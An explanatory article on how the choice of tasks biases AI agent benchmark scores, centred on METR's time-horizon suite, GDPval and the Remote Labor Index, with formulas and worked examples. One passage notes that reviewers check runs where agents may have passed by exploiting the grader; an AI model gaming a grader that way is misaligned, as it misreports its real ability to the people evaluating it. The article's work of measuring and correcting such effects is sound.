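# How the choice of tasks biases AI benchmark scores: measurability, interest, low context and text-only work

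## What a task suite measures and how the choice of tasks can bias the result

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks on which researchers run and score AI agents. An agent is an AI model together with software that gives it tools, such as a command line, and lets it act over many steps. Readers usually take the score to represent a larger body of work (the target work), such as software engineering as a whole. No suite is a random sample of the target work. Suite builders look for tasks that a program can grade, that are neither trivial nor dull, that an outsider can do without weeks of background, and that don't require clicking around on a screen. If agents do better or worse on the included tasks than on the excluded ones, the score will differ from their success on the target work, and this difference is called the selection effect.

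*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used a task suite from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, to show that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the online discussion that followed, a reader asked whether the tasks were an unbiased sample of what a knowledge worker faces, so that 50% success on one-hour tasks would mean 50% success on one-hour work in general. The reader also asked whether the result was instead more impressive than that, because METR had picked moderately interesting tasks, or less impressive, because it had picked measurable ones.

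Thomas Kwa, the paper's corresponding author, replied that METR did not claim the suite represented average knowledge work. He thought it represented fairly well the narrower class of well-defined, low-context, measurable software tasks that need no graphical interface. He also guessed, more speculatively, that results on most other software tasks would be within a factor of about ten of those on the suite. He worried less about whether METR had sampled the narrow class properly than about how relevant those tasks are to real life.

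By this guess, the error could be tenfold in either direction. An agent that can complete one-hour tasks on METR's suite might manage only six-minute tasks on other software work, or it might manage ten-hour ones.

### Success rates and time horizons

The simplest score is a success rate, the share of attempts, or of tasks, that an agent completes to the required standard. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates, the organisation runs each agent six independent times on every task, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process in each run. A program grades the results, and human reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the agent passed by exploiting the grader. When the program gives a sliding score instead of pass or fail, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance.

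A success rate depends on how hard the suite happens to be, so 60% on one suite and 60% on another have little to do with each other. METR's way round this is to express difficulty in human time. It pays baseliners, skilled people who do the same tasks against the clock. Those in the 2025 study were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each agent's results:

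P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. That makes h the agent's 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which it should succeed half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. For any other success rate q the horizon is h · (1/q − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then reach 80% only on tasks of twenty to thirty minutes. (These are human minutes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.)

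An agent that succeeds half the time could have even odds on every task, or it could always solve half the tasks and always fail the rest. METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So most of the 50% comes from differences between tasks of similar length, and much less from chance variation between attempts at the same task. Replacing a few of the tasks that GPT-5 always fails with ones that it always solves and that take humans just as long would therefore raise its horizon.

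A model's measured horizon can change a lot near the top of the suite. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 14.5 hours when he spoke. Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed that to something like eight or twenty hours.

### How selection shifts a success rate

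Sensitivity to single tasks is mostly noise, and more tasks would cure it. Bias is a different matter, and a short derivation shows why.

Take all the tasks in the target work and count each once. Let p(t) be the chance that the agent completes task t, and π(t) the chance that t gets into the suite. The figure of interest is E[p], the average of p over the whole target work. In a suite, each task counts in proportion to its chance of entry, so the score of a large suite settles at

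E[π·p] / E[π].

By the definition of covariance, E[π·p] = E[π]·E[p] + Cov(π, p). Dividing by E[π] and subtracting E[p] leaves

suite mean − true mean = Cov(π, p) / E[π].

This is the selection effect for a success rate. It is positive when the tasks most likely to be included are also the ones the agent is most likely to complete, and negative in the opposite case. If a task's chance of inclusion is unrelated to the agent's chance of completing it, the effect is zero, and even a small, unusual suite gives the right success rate on average. The formula doesn't include the number of tasks, so doubling a suite by the same rules makes the estimate more precise but leaves the bias unchanged.

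In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) named the task distribution as the most important source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates, often worth a factor of two in each direction, and noted that its confidence intervals already include it. METR computes these intervals by bootstrap, redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the suite and refitting the curve each time. The spread therefore shows how far the result would move if METR had collected other tasks of the same kinds. It doesn't account for kinds of work that had no chance of entering the suite, because they never appear in a redraw.

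An example with invented figures illustrates the identity. Suppose the target work has 100 tasks. Forty are checkable, meaning that success can be established easily and with little dispute, and the agent completes 80% of these. It completes 40% of the other sixty, so its true success rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%. A suite builder includes each checkable task with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05. On average, the suite contains 20 checkable tasks, of which the agent completes 16, and 3 others, of which it completes 1.2. The score is 17.2 / 23, or 74.8%, which is 18.8 points above the true success rate. The identity gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.172 − 0.23 × 0.56 = 0.0432, and dividing this by the average inclusion probability of 0.23 gives 0.188.

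In the example so far, choosing measurable tasks makes the result less impressive. But suite builders also avoid dull work. We can add this to the example by assuming that half the tasks in each group are routine, that the agent does better on routine tasks, and that the builder keeps them only a quarter as often as non-routine ones.

| Kind of task | Number in the target work | Success rate | Entry chance | Expected number in the suite |
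|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, routine | 20 | 95% | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| Checkable, non-routine | 20 | 65% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Not checkable, routine | 30 | 55% | 0.0125 | 0.375 |
| Not checkable, non-routine | 30 | 25% | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The true rate is still 56%, but the score falls to 65.8%. Favoring checkable tasks had raised the score by 18.8 points, and favoring interesting ones lowers it by 9. With these figures, the second bias could never fully cancel the first, because a builder who threw out every routine task would still get 59.8%. With a larger gap between routine and non-routine work, the score could fall below the true rate. Both biases act at once, so whether the result looks more or less impressive than it should depends on their relative sizes.

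METR's own suite has biases in both directions. Kwa and colleagues list ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores them all, no other agents take part, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom ruins an attempt, and the environment mostly changes only when the agent acts on it. Most of these differences probably help the agent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more generally that mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work. In the other direction, one of the Kwa paper's main authors says in a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026) that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two. This selects tasks on p itself, which lowers the score.

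### From success rates to horizons

A modest bias in success rates produces a large bias in the horizon because the fitted curve is shallow. Suppose task selection multiplies the agent's odds of success by the same factor k at every task length. This adds (log k)/β to log h in the formula, so it multiplies the horizon by k^(1/β). For example, an agent whose 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon has a β of about 0.86. If selection raises its success rate at some length from 50% to 65%, its odds rise by a factor of 1.86 and its horizon roughly doubles.

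If METR's suite is easier for the agent than the other software work by Kwa's full factor of ten, then at the task length where the agent completes half of METR's tasks, it would complete only about 12% of the other work. If the suite is harder by the same factor, the agent would complete about 88%.

Errors in task length can bias a horizon but not a success rate. Because the formula contains only the ratio of h to t, doubling the recorded length of every task doubles the fitted horizon, even though the agent has done nothing different. A horizon can therefore be biased both by the choice of tasks and by the estimates of how long people need for them. Critics tend to conflate these two problems. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects both to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of baseliners, but these complaints should be kept separate because fixing one problem would not fix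 the other.

Timing errors can also bias the result in either direction. METR says its lengths probably overestimate the time an expert needs, because baseliners know much less about the task than a professional who does equivalent work as their job. On a few real issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Overstated lengths inflate the horizon. Kwa and colleagues describe an opposite bias, which arises because they count only successful attempts. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of baseliners succeed. The average leaves out people who would have succeeded slowly, so the recorded time may be too short.

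Even purely random errors in task times do not average out. METR estimates that 80% of single baseline times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With data this noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so an agent that solves them gets too much credit. METR's rough correction would cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

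### Errors in level and errors in trend

How much these biases matter depends on how someone uses the score. An error in level multiplies every agent's horizon by about the same factor. On METR's chart, which plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error in trend grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next, so it distorts the apparent speed of progress.

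Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single time horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, but models tend to succeed on the same ones, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Therefore, if a suite happens to contain easier tasks, all the horizons rise together, which affects the slope less than the individual horizons.

An error in the level of the horizon shifts a forecast much less than an error in its growth rate. The paper's example starts from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, agents reach one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Errors in level now matter even less because growth has sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on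 METR's 2026 update of its suite, puts recent growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. At the recent pace, a tenfold error in level shifts a forecast by about a year.

The defence of the trend depends on Kwa's guess that the factor is constant, and there is reason to doubt that. As METR observes in its January note, any task that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces whatever earns reward. Developers train heavily in this way, so the property that gets a task into a suite may also make models improve on it unusually fast. The simple version of the example had 40 checkable tasks and 60 others. If the next model gains 10 points on the checkable tasks and 2 points on the others, its true success rate rises by 5.2 points, but its score rises by 9.0. The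 suite then exaggerates progress by more than 70%, even though its tasks and entry rules are the same as before.

Something like this may be happening. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index behind this estimate covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement. Naam goes further, arguing that the gap between forecasts and companies' real-world data widens every month, in which case no constant factor could correct the forecasts.

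The best counterevidence comes from METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", a count of up to 16 features that real work often has and benchmark tasks often lack, such as an irreplaceable resource or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is evidence of a shared trend, but it is limited because no task in the comparison scored above 8, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

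Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans can also distort a trend, and here the evidence is more direct. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software for which annotators had estimated how long a fix would take. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotations probably explain part of the difference. METR had baseliners do four of the issues marked as taking under 15 minutes, and they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Weaker models depend on such easy issues for most of their successes, so understating the times lowers their horizons more than those of stronger models and makes the trend steeper. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1, the strongest model in the comparison, had horizons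 of 39 and 51 minutes.

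## Deciding which work the score should stand for

Estimating a selection effect requires a definition of the target work, such as everything US lawyers do on a computer, and a list of that work from which to draw tasks. Statisticians call this list a sampling frame. One candidate is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people do in each occupation. Another is the record of jobs that clients have posted on a freelance marketplace. Work missing from the list can't enter the suite, however carefully the builder samples.

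### Counting tasks, hours or wages

The definition must also specify how much each task counts. The true success rate E[p] gives every task the same weight. If task t has weight w(t), the true rate becomes E[w·p] / E[w]. The weight could be the hours a person needs for the task, or those hours multiplied by the hourly wage.

Suppose an office gets through 100 tasks in a month and an agent tries all of them (the figures are invented).

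| Kind of task | Number | Hours each | Hourly wage | Success rate | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer email | 60 | 0.5 | $30 | 90% | 60% | 9% | 5% |
| Contract review | 30 | 4 | $80 | 60% | 30% | 34% | 52% |
| Product video | 10 | 20 | $40 | 20% | 10% | 57% | 43% |

The agent completes 54 emails, 18 reviews and 2 videos, so its success rate is 74% by count. Weighted by hours, the rate is only 40%, because the videos take up more than half of the working time. Weighted by wages, it is 44%, because contract reviewers are expensive and the agent is fairly good at their work. The count is the right measure for predicting how often the agent will complete a request, but estimating how much working time or payroll it could take over requires weighting by hours or wages.

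A drawback of counting tasks is that the success rate depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If the office logged each video as ten two-hour steps, and the agent still succeeded on 20% of the steps, there would be 190 tasks and the success rate by count would drop to 48%. The rates by hours and wages would stay the same.

Weighting tasks by hours or wages has a different drawback: a few large jobs can dominate the score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of 1,320 tasks that OpenAI commissioned from professionals in many fields. Each task's value is its completion time multiplied by the median wage in the occupation. The median task is worth $147 and the most valuable about $32,000. That one task is less than 0.1% of the suite by count but about 6% by value.

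The choice of weight affects real results too. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so weighting by hours would lower their scores. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports results both by count and in dollars for 240 freelance projects. The best agent at the time, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The order of the agents also changes. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). Those percentages represent about five and four completed projects, so they are weak evidence for ranking one agent above the other.

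### Which US jobs existing benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 task instances, with 1,016 US occupations. It includes a benchmark if agents act step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of its tasks correspond to real work.

Wang and colleagues built two classifications from O\*NET, one by field of work, with 23 job families, and one by activity, with 41 entries such as "getting information". They drew 10,288 of the tasks, sampling the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches added little coverage. They then used a language model to match each task, based on its instructions, to one or more entries in each classification. Human annotators checked a sample and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the matches. Wang and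 colleagues then compared the distribution of tasks with government data on employment and pay.

The tasks are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. Other mostly digital fields hardly appear. By their estimate, management work is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital but accounts for 0.7%. Management looks even more underrepresented when fields are weighted by pay, because managers earn a large share of all wages.

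Benchmarks cover work activities just as unevenly. Their tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Most jobs also involve working with other people, such as coordinating a team or advising a client, but benchmarks include almost none of these activities.

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to "methodological convenience". Benchmark builders favor fields where they can state a task in a few sentences and verify the result easily. This explanation fits the data, especially the lack of work with other people, but the study didn't test it against others. For example, people who build benchmarks tend to know programming better than law, and AI companies want agents that can program. Wang and colleagues point out that software can do tasks in many other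 fields, so some of the concentration may be justified.

The exact shares deserve some caution because the sampling rule was designed to capture the variety within each benchmark, not to preserve proportions across benchmarks. Each example also counts equally, whether every AI company reports its benchmark or nobody uses it. A match shows only that a task relates to a field, and many of the tasks are simplified versions of the work, so even the covered fields may be poorly represented. These problems could move the figures for law or management by a point or two, but they are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

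### Sampling from occupations

GDPval tries to choose its tasks by starting from the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This produced 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work.

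GDPval therefore selects occupations by wages, but it gives large occupations no more tasks than small ones. Still, Wang and colleagues found that it covers more fields and activities than any other benchmark in their study, even though they looked only at its 220 public tasks.

Before anyone writes a task, GDPval excludes small sectors, physical jobs and any digital occupation outside its sector's top five. It may also leave out the 40% of work that isn't digital in an occupation that only just qualifies. Patwardhan and colleagues further exclude work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. For example, one GDPval task has an account manager at a medical equipment company prepare a quote for a client, but the conversation in which the manager finds out what the client needs would be out of scope.

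O\*NET also lists kinds of work rather than individual pieces of it, so the professionals had to choose which pieces to write up. Reviewers rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for representativeness. But a reviewer looking at one task at a time could rate every task as typical without noticing that the collection leaves out, for example, all work that begins with a vague request.

### Sampling from freelance markets

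OpenAI built SWE-Lancer from more than 1,400 software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, for which clients had paid over $1 million in total. In some tasks the agent writes code, which is checked with tests written by engineers. In others it chooses between technical proposals, and its choice is correct if it matches the original manager's. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model in early 2025, passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management ones, earning about $403,000. That total combines two quite different kinds of work, so an agent could raise it by improving at either.

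The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a wider range of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 job categories and removed those that involve physical labor (e.g. local photography), a long wait for results (e.g. search engine optimization) or output that is hard to inspect in a web browser (e.g. back-end software). They advertised in the remaining 43 categories for freelancers willing to sell past work, paying an average of $41 per project. Further checks reduced the 550 projects to 240, covering 23 categories. The index also leaves out work that involves ongoing client contact, such as tutoring, or teamwork, such as project management.

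Most of the selection happened before the researchers were involved, though. By the time a job appears on Upwork, a client has separated it from the rest of the business, written a brief and decided that a stranger could do it. Work that depends on knowing the company tends to stay with employees. Freelancers then chose which projects to sell, and each project had to come with a successful deliverable. Mazeika and colleagues found that the projects' average completion time matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. This suggests the projects are typical in length, but not whether the briefs were unusually clear or the clients unusually easy to please.

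Freelance demand also changes in response to AI. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. If clients stop posting jobs they can give to a chatbot, a new sample will contain fewer of the jobs AI does well, and scores could fall even as agents improve. A fixed suite avoids this problem but gradually comes to represent a market that no longer exists. Most of the projects with dates in the Remote Labor Index were already up to five years old when it came out.

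### Sampling for a forecast

METR wants to forecast when agents will be able to do long software and AI research projects on their own, so its target deliberately excludes almost every occupation. That exclusion is a bias only if someone reads the result as a statement about work in general. Within software, the tasks represent the well-defined, low-context part, as Kwa acknowledged.

This approach is weaker in one respect, because it has no obvious list to sample from. GDPval's builders could justify including an occupation by its total wages, and Mazeika and colleagues could compare their projects with other Upwork jobs. A suite for forecasting AI research depends more on its builders' judgement of which tasks matter, and outsiders have less to check that judgement against.

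### Why two suites of real work disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both meant to measure economically valuable work, and both use human judges to compare an agent's output with a professional's. OpenAI reported in its 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 that the model won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. But in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the same model matched or beat the professional on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and its Fable 5 15.8%, which is also the top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

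A stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GDPval's standard is, if anything, harder to meet. An output fails on the Remote Labor Index if a reasonable client would reject it. On GDPval, even an acceptable output loses if the expert prefers the human one. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

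The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index stays flat or goes up slightly as human completion time rises. Length is therefore probably not the explanation, even though the freelance projects take people 28.9 hours on average, more than three times as long as GDPval tasks. Models can fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet they need only minutes for some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours.

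Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, report that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software. Agents now get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. Some of the rise in scores since 2025 must come from the extra time and software, but GPT-5.5 had both and still scored 6.3%.

The remaining explanation is the kind of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, with documents and spreadsheets as output, whereas the Remote Labor Index leans towards 3D models, video, audio and design because human judges have to be able to see or hear the result. Choosing work that is convenient to judge therefore moves the index away from programming, the opposite of the pattern that Wang and colleagues found across benchmarks as a whole. The few successes in the first round fit this explanation,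 since they included report writing, data visualisation in code, and simple audio and image jobs. How the tasks came about probably matters too. Experts wrote the GDPval tasks for the suite and supplied all the necessary information, while clients had commissioned most of the index's projects for their own use.

Neither suite measures how common its kind of work is in the wider economy, and the overall success rate depends heavily on that. As a rough illustration, if 90% of an office's work resembled GDPval and 10% resembled the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 would succeed on about 77% of it. If the proportions were reversed, it would succeed on about 14%.

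The two suites are more similar in the progress they show. Between the original papers and these 2026 results, the best score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% on GDPval and from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Converted to odds, the scores rose about sixfold and sevenfold. The comparison is loose, because the models and dates differ and the index's agents got better tools, but it suggests that the suites differ mainly in the level of their scores.

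GDPval is also running out of room to show improvement. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, don't include it. They include other tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, where the model scores 41.4%. Artificial Analysis still ranks new models on its own version of GDPval, where Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1,866 points and two other models are within ten points of it. As Brand and Burnham explain, that version compares models with one another, so its scores can't show how often a model matches a professional.

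### The case for a narrow target

A broad suite of tasks is valuable for questions about the economy, but it can obscure the warning signs of one particular risk. Suppose the worry is that agents will take over AI research and speed up their own development. Tasks such as animating an advertisement have little bearing on that risk, yet they count toward the score. If computer and mathematical work has 7.6% of the weight, an agent that went from failing at all of it to succeeding at all of it would raise its overall score by only 7.6 points. AI research is a small part of that category, so an agent could become good at it with almost no change in the score.

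A narrow target also allows some measurements that a broad one doesn't. A time horizon requires success to fall as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety tried this kind of analysis on the Remote Labor Index and concluded that it fits poorly, because the projects differ in too many other ways. When success barely changes with task length, β in the horizon formula is close to zero, and no task length separates what the agent can do from what it can't. The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within specific domains such as coding, which is where METR uses the method.

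A narrow target doesn't remove the selection effect, because the suite still has to represent the work within that target. AI research includes deciding which experiments are worth running and persuading colleagues to give up computing time for them. If the suite contains only experiments that someone else has already specified, the warning may come too early. An early warning is acceptable for some purposes, since a false alarm can do much less harm than a missed one, but the builder should decide this in advance and say so.

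A stronger objection applies to narrow suites as a group. Wang and colleagues regard benchmarks as a primary driver of agent development, and they worry that the current concentration of benchmarks in a few fields steers developers away from others where agents could do more good. This is a good reason for somebody to build suites for law and management, but it gives METR little reason to add legal tasks to a suite about AI research, where they would only make the warning harder to interpret.

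## Assembling the suite: the filters a task passes through

A piece of work becomes a benchmark task only if somebody proposes it, writes instructions, builds an environment and a scoring program, and gets a person to try it. Some candidates drop out at every stage. If s₁(t), s₂(t) and so on are the chances that task t survives each stage it reaches, its chance of entering the suite is their product:

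π(t) = s₁(t) · s₂(t) · … · sₖ(t).

Mild preferences compound across stages. If checkable tasks have an 80% chance of surviving each of four stages and other tasks have a 50% chance, the checkable ones are 6.6 times as likely to enter the suite.

METR's 2025 suite shows these stages in unusual detail. Kwa and colleagues assembled its 170 tasks from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Example |
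|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97, in 46 families of similar tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a script that trains a language model run faster |
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |

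### Proposals and written instructions

METR bought some of its tasks from outside contributors. According to the *Introduction* to its task development guide, it offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete a task. The scheme paid out more than $100,000 and closed to new submissions in November 2024. At that rate, a 20-hour task paid $6,000 and a two-hour task $600, so contributors had a financial incentive to propose long tasks.

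METR wanted long tasks. *Bounty*, an early call for tasks, asked for work that would take a professional more than two hours, and *Desiderata*, a later brief to contributors, set the ideal minimum at six hours. METR reasoned that it could easily make a hard task easier by adding guidance or part of the solution. Short, routine jobs were unlikely to enter through these calls, although HCAST as a whole includes many short tasks.

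In the brief, METR also preferred tasks that an agent could complete by writing code, typing commands or otherwise handling text. It was unlikely to accept tasks that involve persuading people, because such tasks are hard to evaluate objectively, even though it considered persuasion relevant to many of the dangers it wanted to measure.

METR often suggested a substitute for an unsuitable idea, which makes it possible to see what was lost.

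| First idea | METR's objection | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Create a video game for people to play | Scoring by hand takes time | Create a payment system that passes automated tests |
| Monitor a company network and detect an attack | Needs many virtual machines | Find the attack in the network's logs |
| Persuade a person playing a crime victim to send Bitcoin | Needs a person for every run | Build a phishing site that looks like a real cryptocurrency exchange |
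| Write an interpreter for Python | Models have probably trained on Python's own code | Write an interpreter for a new, obscure language |

The payment system doesn't have to be fun, the attack in the logs is already over, and nobody has to fall for the phishing site. These changes probably make the work easier for an agent, but the obscure language makes it harder. Much real programming repeats published work, and an agent that remembers the published solution can use it on the job. Excluding such tasks measures problem-solving more cleanly, but it may understate success at ordinary work.

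Contributors then wrote a specification. METR's *Specification* page suggests including the prompt, the resources available to the agent, the steps required, the likely bottlenecks and a scoring rubric. METR would reply within a few days on whether the task was ready to build. Contributors have to know in advance what a good result looks like, so projects whose goal only becomes clear halfway through are hard to specify this way.

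The instructions in HCAST run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, usually with some code, data or documentation. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a unit of work that can be cut out and finished within a time limit usually needs much less context than a typical task in the middle of a larger project.

### The environment and the scoring program

METR wanted each task to behave the same way on every run. Live websites change or shut down, so METR preferred local copies of online services and documentation, ideally on a single virtual machine. Agents could not do anything dangerous or illegal in the real world. Where possible, the task also had to look harmless, because a model's refusal to do a realistic hacking task doesn't show whether it could do it. Avoiding refusals is sensible in a test of dangerous capabilities, but a security company that uses the same model will encounter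 them, so such a suite will overstate how much of the company's work the model completes.

METR wanted its tasks to keep some of the friction of real work, with much of the difficulty coming from "mundane difficulties with actually doing things", such as a broken Python setup, messy data or unhelpful search results. But its brief also ruled out tasks that are difficult for incidental reasons, so a contributor with a broken software package had to decide whether it was a realistic obstacle or a bug in the task.

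The brief allowed human scoring if it was quick and objective, but every task in the 2025 suite has a scoring program, so a task that needed a human grader could earn its author a bounty and still be left out. Automatic scoring also changes the tasks that remain, for instance by restricting the format of the answer. In one of METR's examples, a digital forensics problem has a yes-or-no answer that an agent could guess half the time, so METR's version asks for a random string of ten characters.

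### The human trial and what payment encouraged

Before accepting most tasks, METR required a trial by someone who had relevant skills and the same resources as the agent but hadn't written the task. The trial was meant to expose missing files, unclear instructions and loopholes. METR's *Quality Assurance* page lists two exceptions. A task with a track record, such as a homework assignment the contributor had once completed, could skip the full trial. If a task was too long to test in full, the tester could read the instructions, explore the environment, describe an approach and use hints or partial solutions to get through it faster.

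Kwa and colleagues report that people had completed every task in the 2025 suite at least once, though many of these attempts were by METR's own staff or outside the normal timing conditions. An agent's failure therefore can't mean that the task was impossible. But this filter also excludes solvable problems that nobody available managed to solve.

The trial also influenced the recorded length of some tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the incentives for one task. The contributor had to recruit the tester, and both earned more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so METR's estimate of its length depended mainly on those reported hours. The contributor was confident that both of them had been honest but worried that others might be tempted to overstate their hours. METR's data lists the easy version of this task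 at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, which is almost certainly wrong.

METR also encouraged testers to use AI to finish faster. Kwa and colleagues drew on trial runs when they estimated the length of tasks without a successful baseline. Exaggerated hours would make those estimates too long, and AI assistance would make them too short.

When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the forecast hardly changed, possibly because most of those tasks were too hard for any agent of the time. The contributor pointed out that errors in the estimates will start to matter once agents succeed on such tasks.

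METR's privacy rules also relied on trust. Contributors had to keep their tasks off the public web and avoid AI assistants that might train on them. HCAST has four privacy levels, from fully private to easy to memorize, but METR could hardly have found out if a contributor had reused an idea elsewhere. A leak would raise scores, probably more for newer models, because their training data is more recent.

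The contributor tested this by keeping only the fully private HCAST tasks, 32 of the suite's 170, and the forecast for month-long tasks at first moved back by many years. METR researchers replied that this had also removed all the very short tasks, which anchor the early part of the trend. With the SWAA tasks restored, the delay shrank to about half a year, or two years if the trend started with GPT-4o. One of the paper's authors estimated that using only 32 tasks makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide, even before accounting for the shorter trend, so the test can't rule out a modest effect from leaks.

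### Timing people, and writing tasks blind

Kwa and colleagues collected 558 timed attempts by human baseliners at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and for speed. According to one co-author, the baselining cost more than $150,000.

When every baseliner failed a task, the researchers could still keep it and estimate its length themselves, as they did for 21 HCAST tasks. Dropping these tasks would have made the suite's task lengths more reliable but removed some of its hardest problems. How METR treats failed attempts also affects the lengths of the other tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

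On RE-Bench, METR gave baseliners eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the pass mark for agents at the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours. These baseliners could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than an unaided person would reach, which would make agents look worse.

METR wrote the SWAA tasks because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do almost nothing in HCAST, where the shortest tasks take about a minute. The SWAA tasks involve choosing a file, deciding which team should handle an alert, routing a request, completing a word of code, or doing simple arithmetic. The writers produced 71 tasks without running any models. METR employees then tried each task three or four times, and the researchers dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

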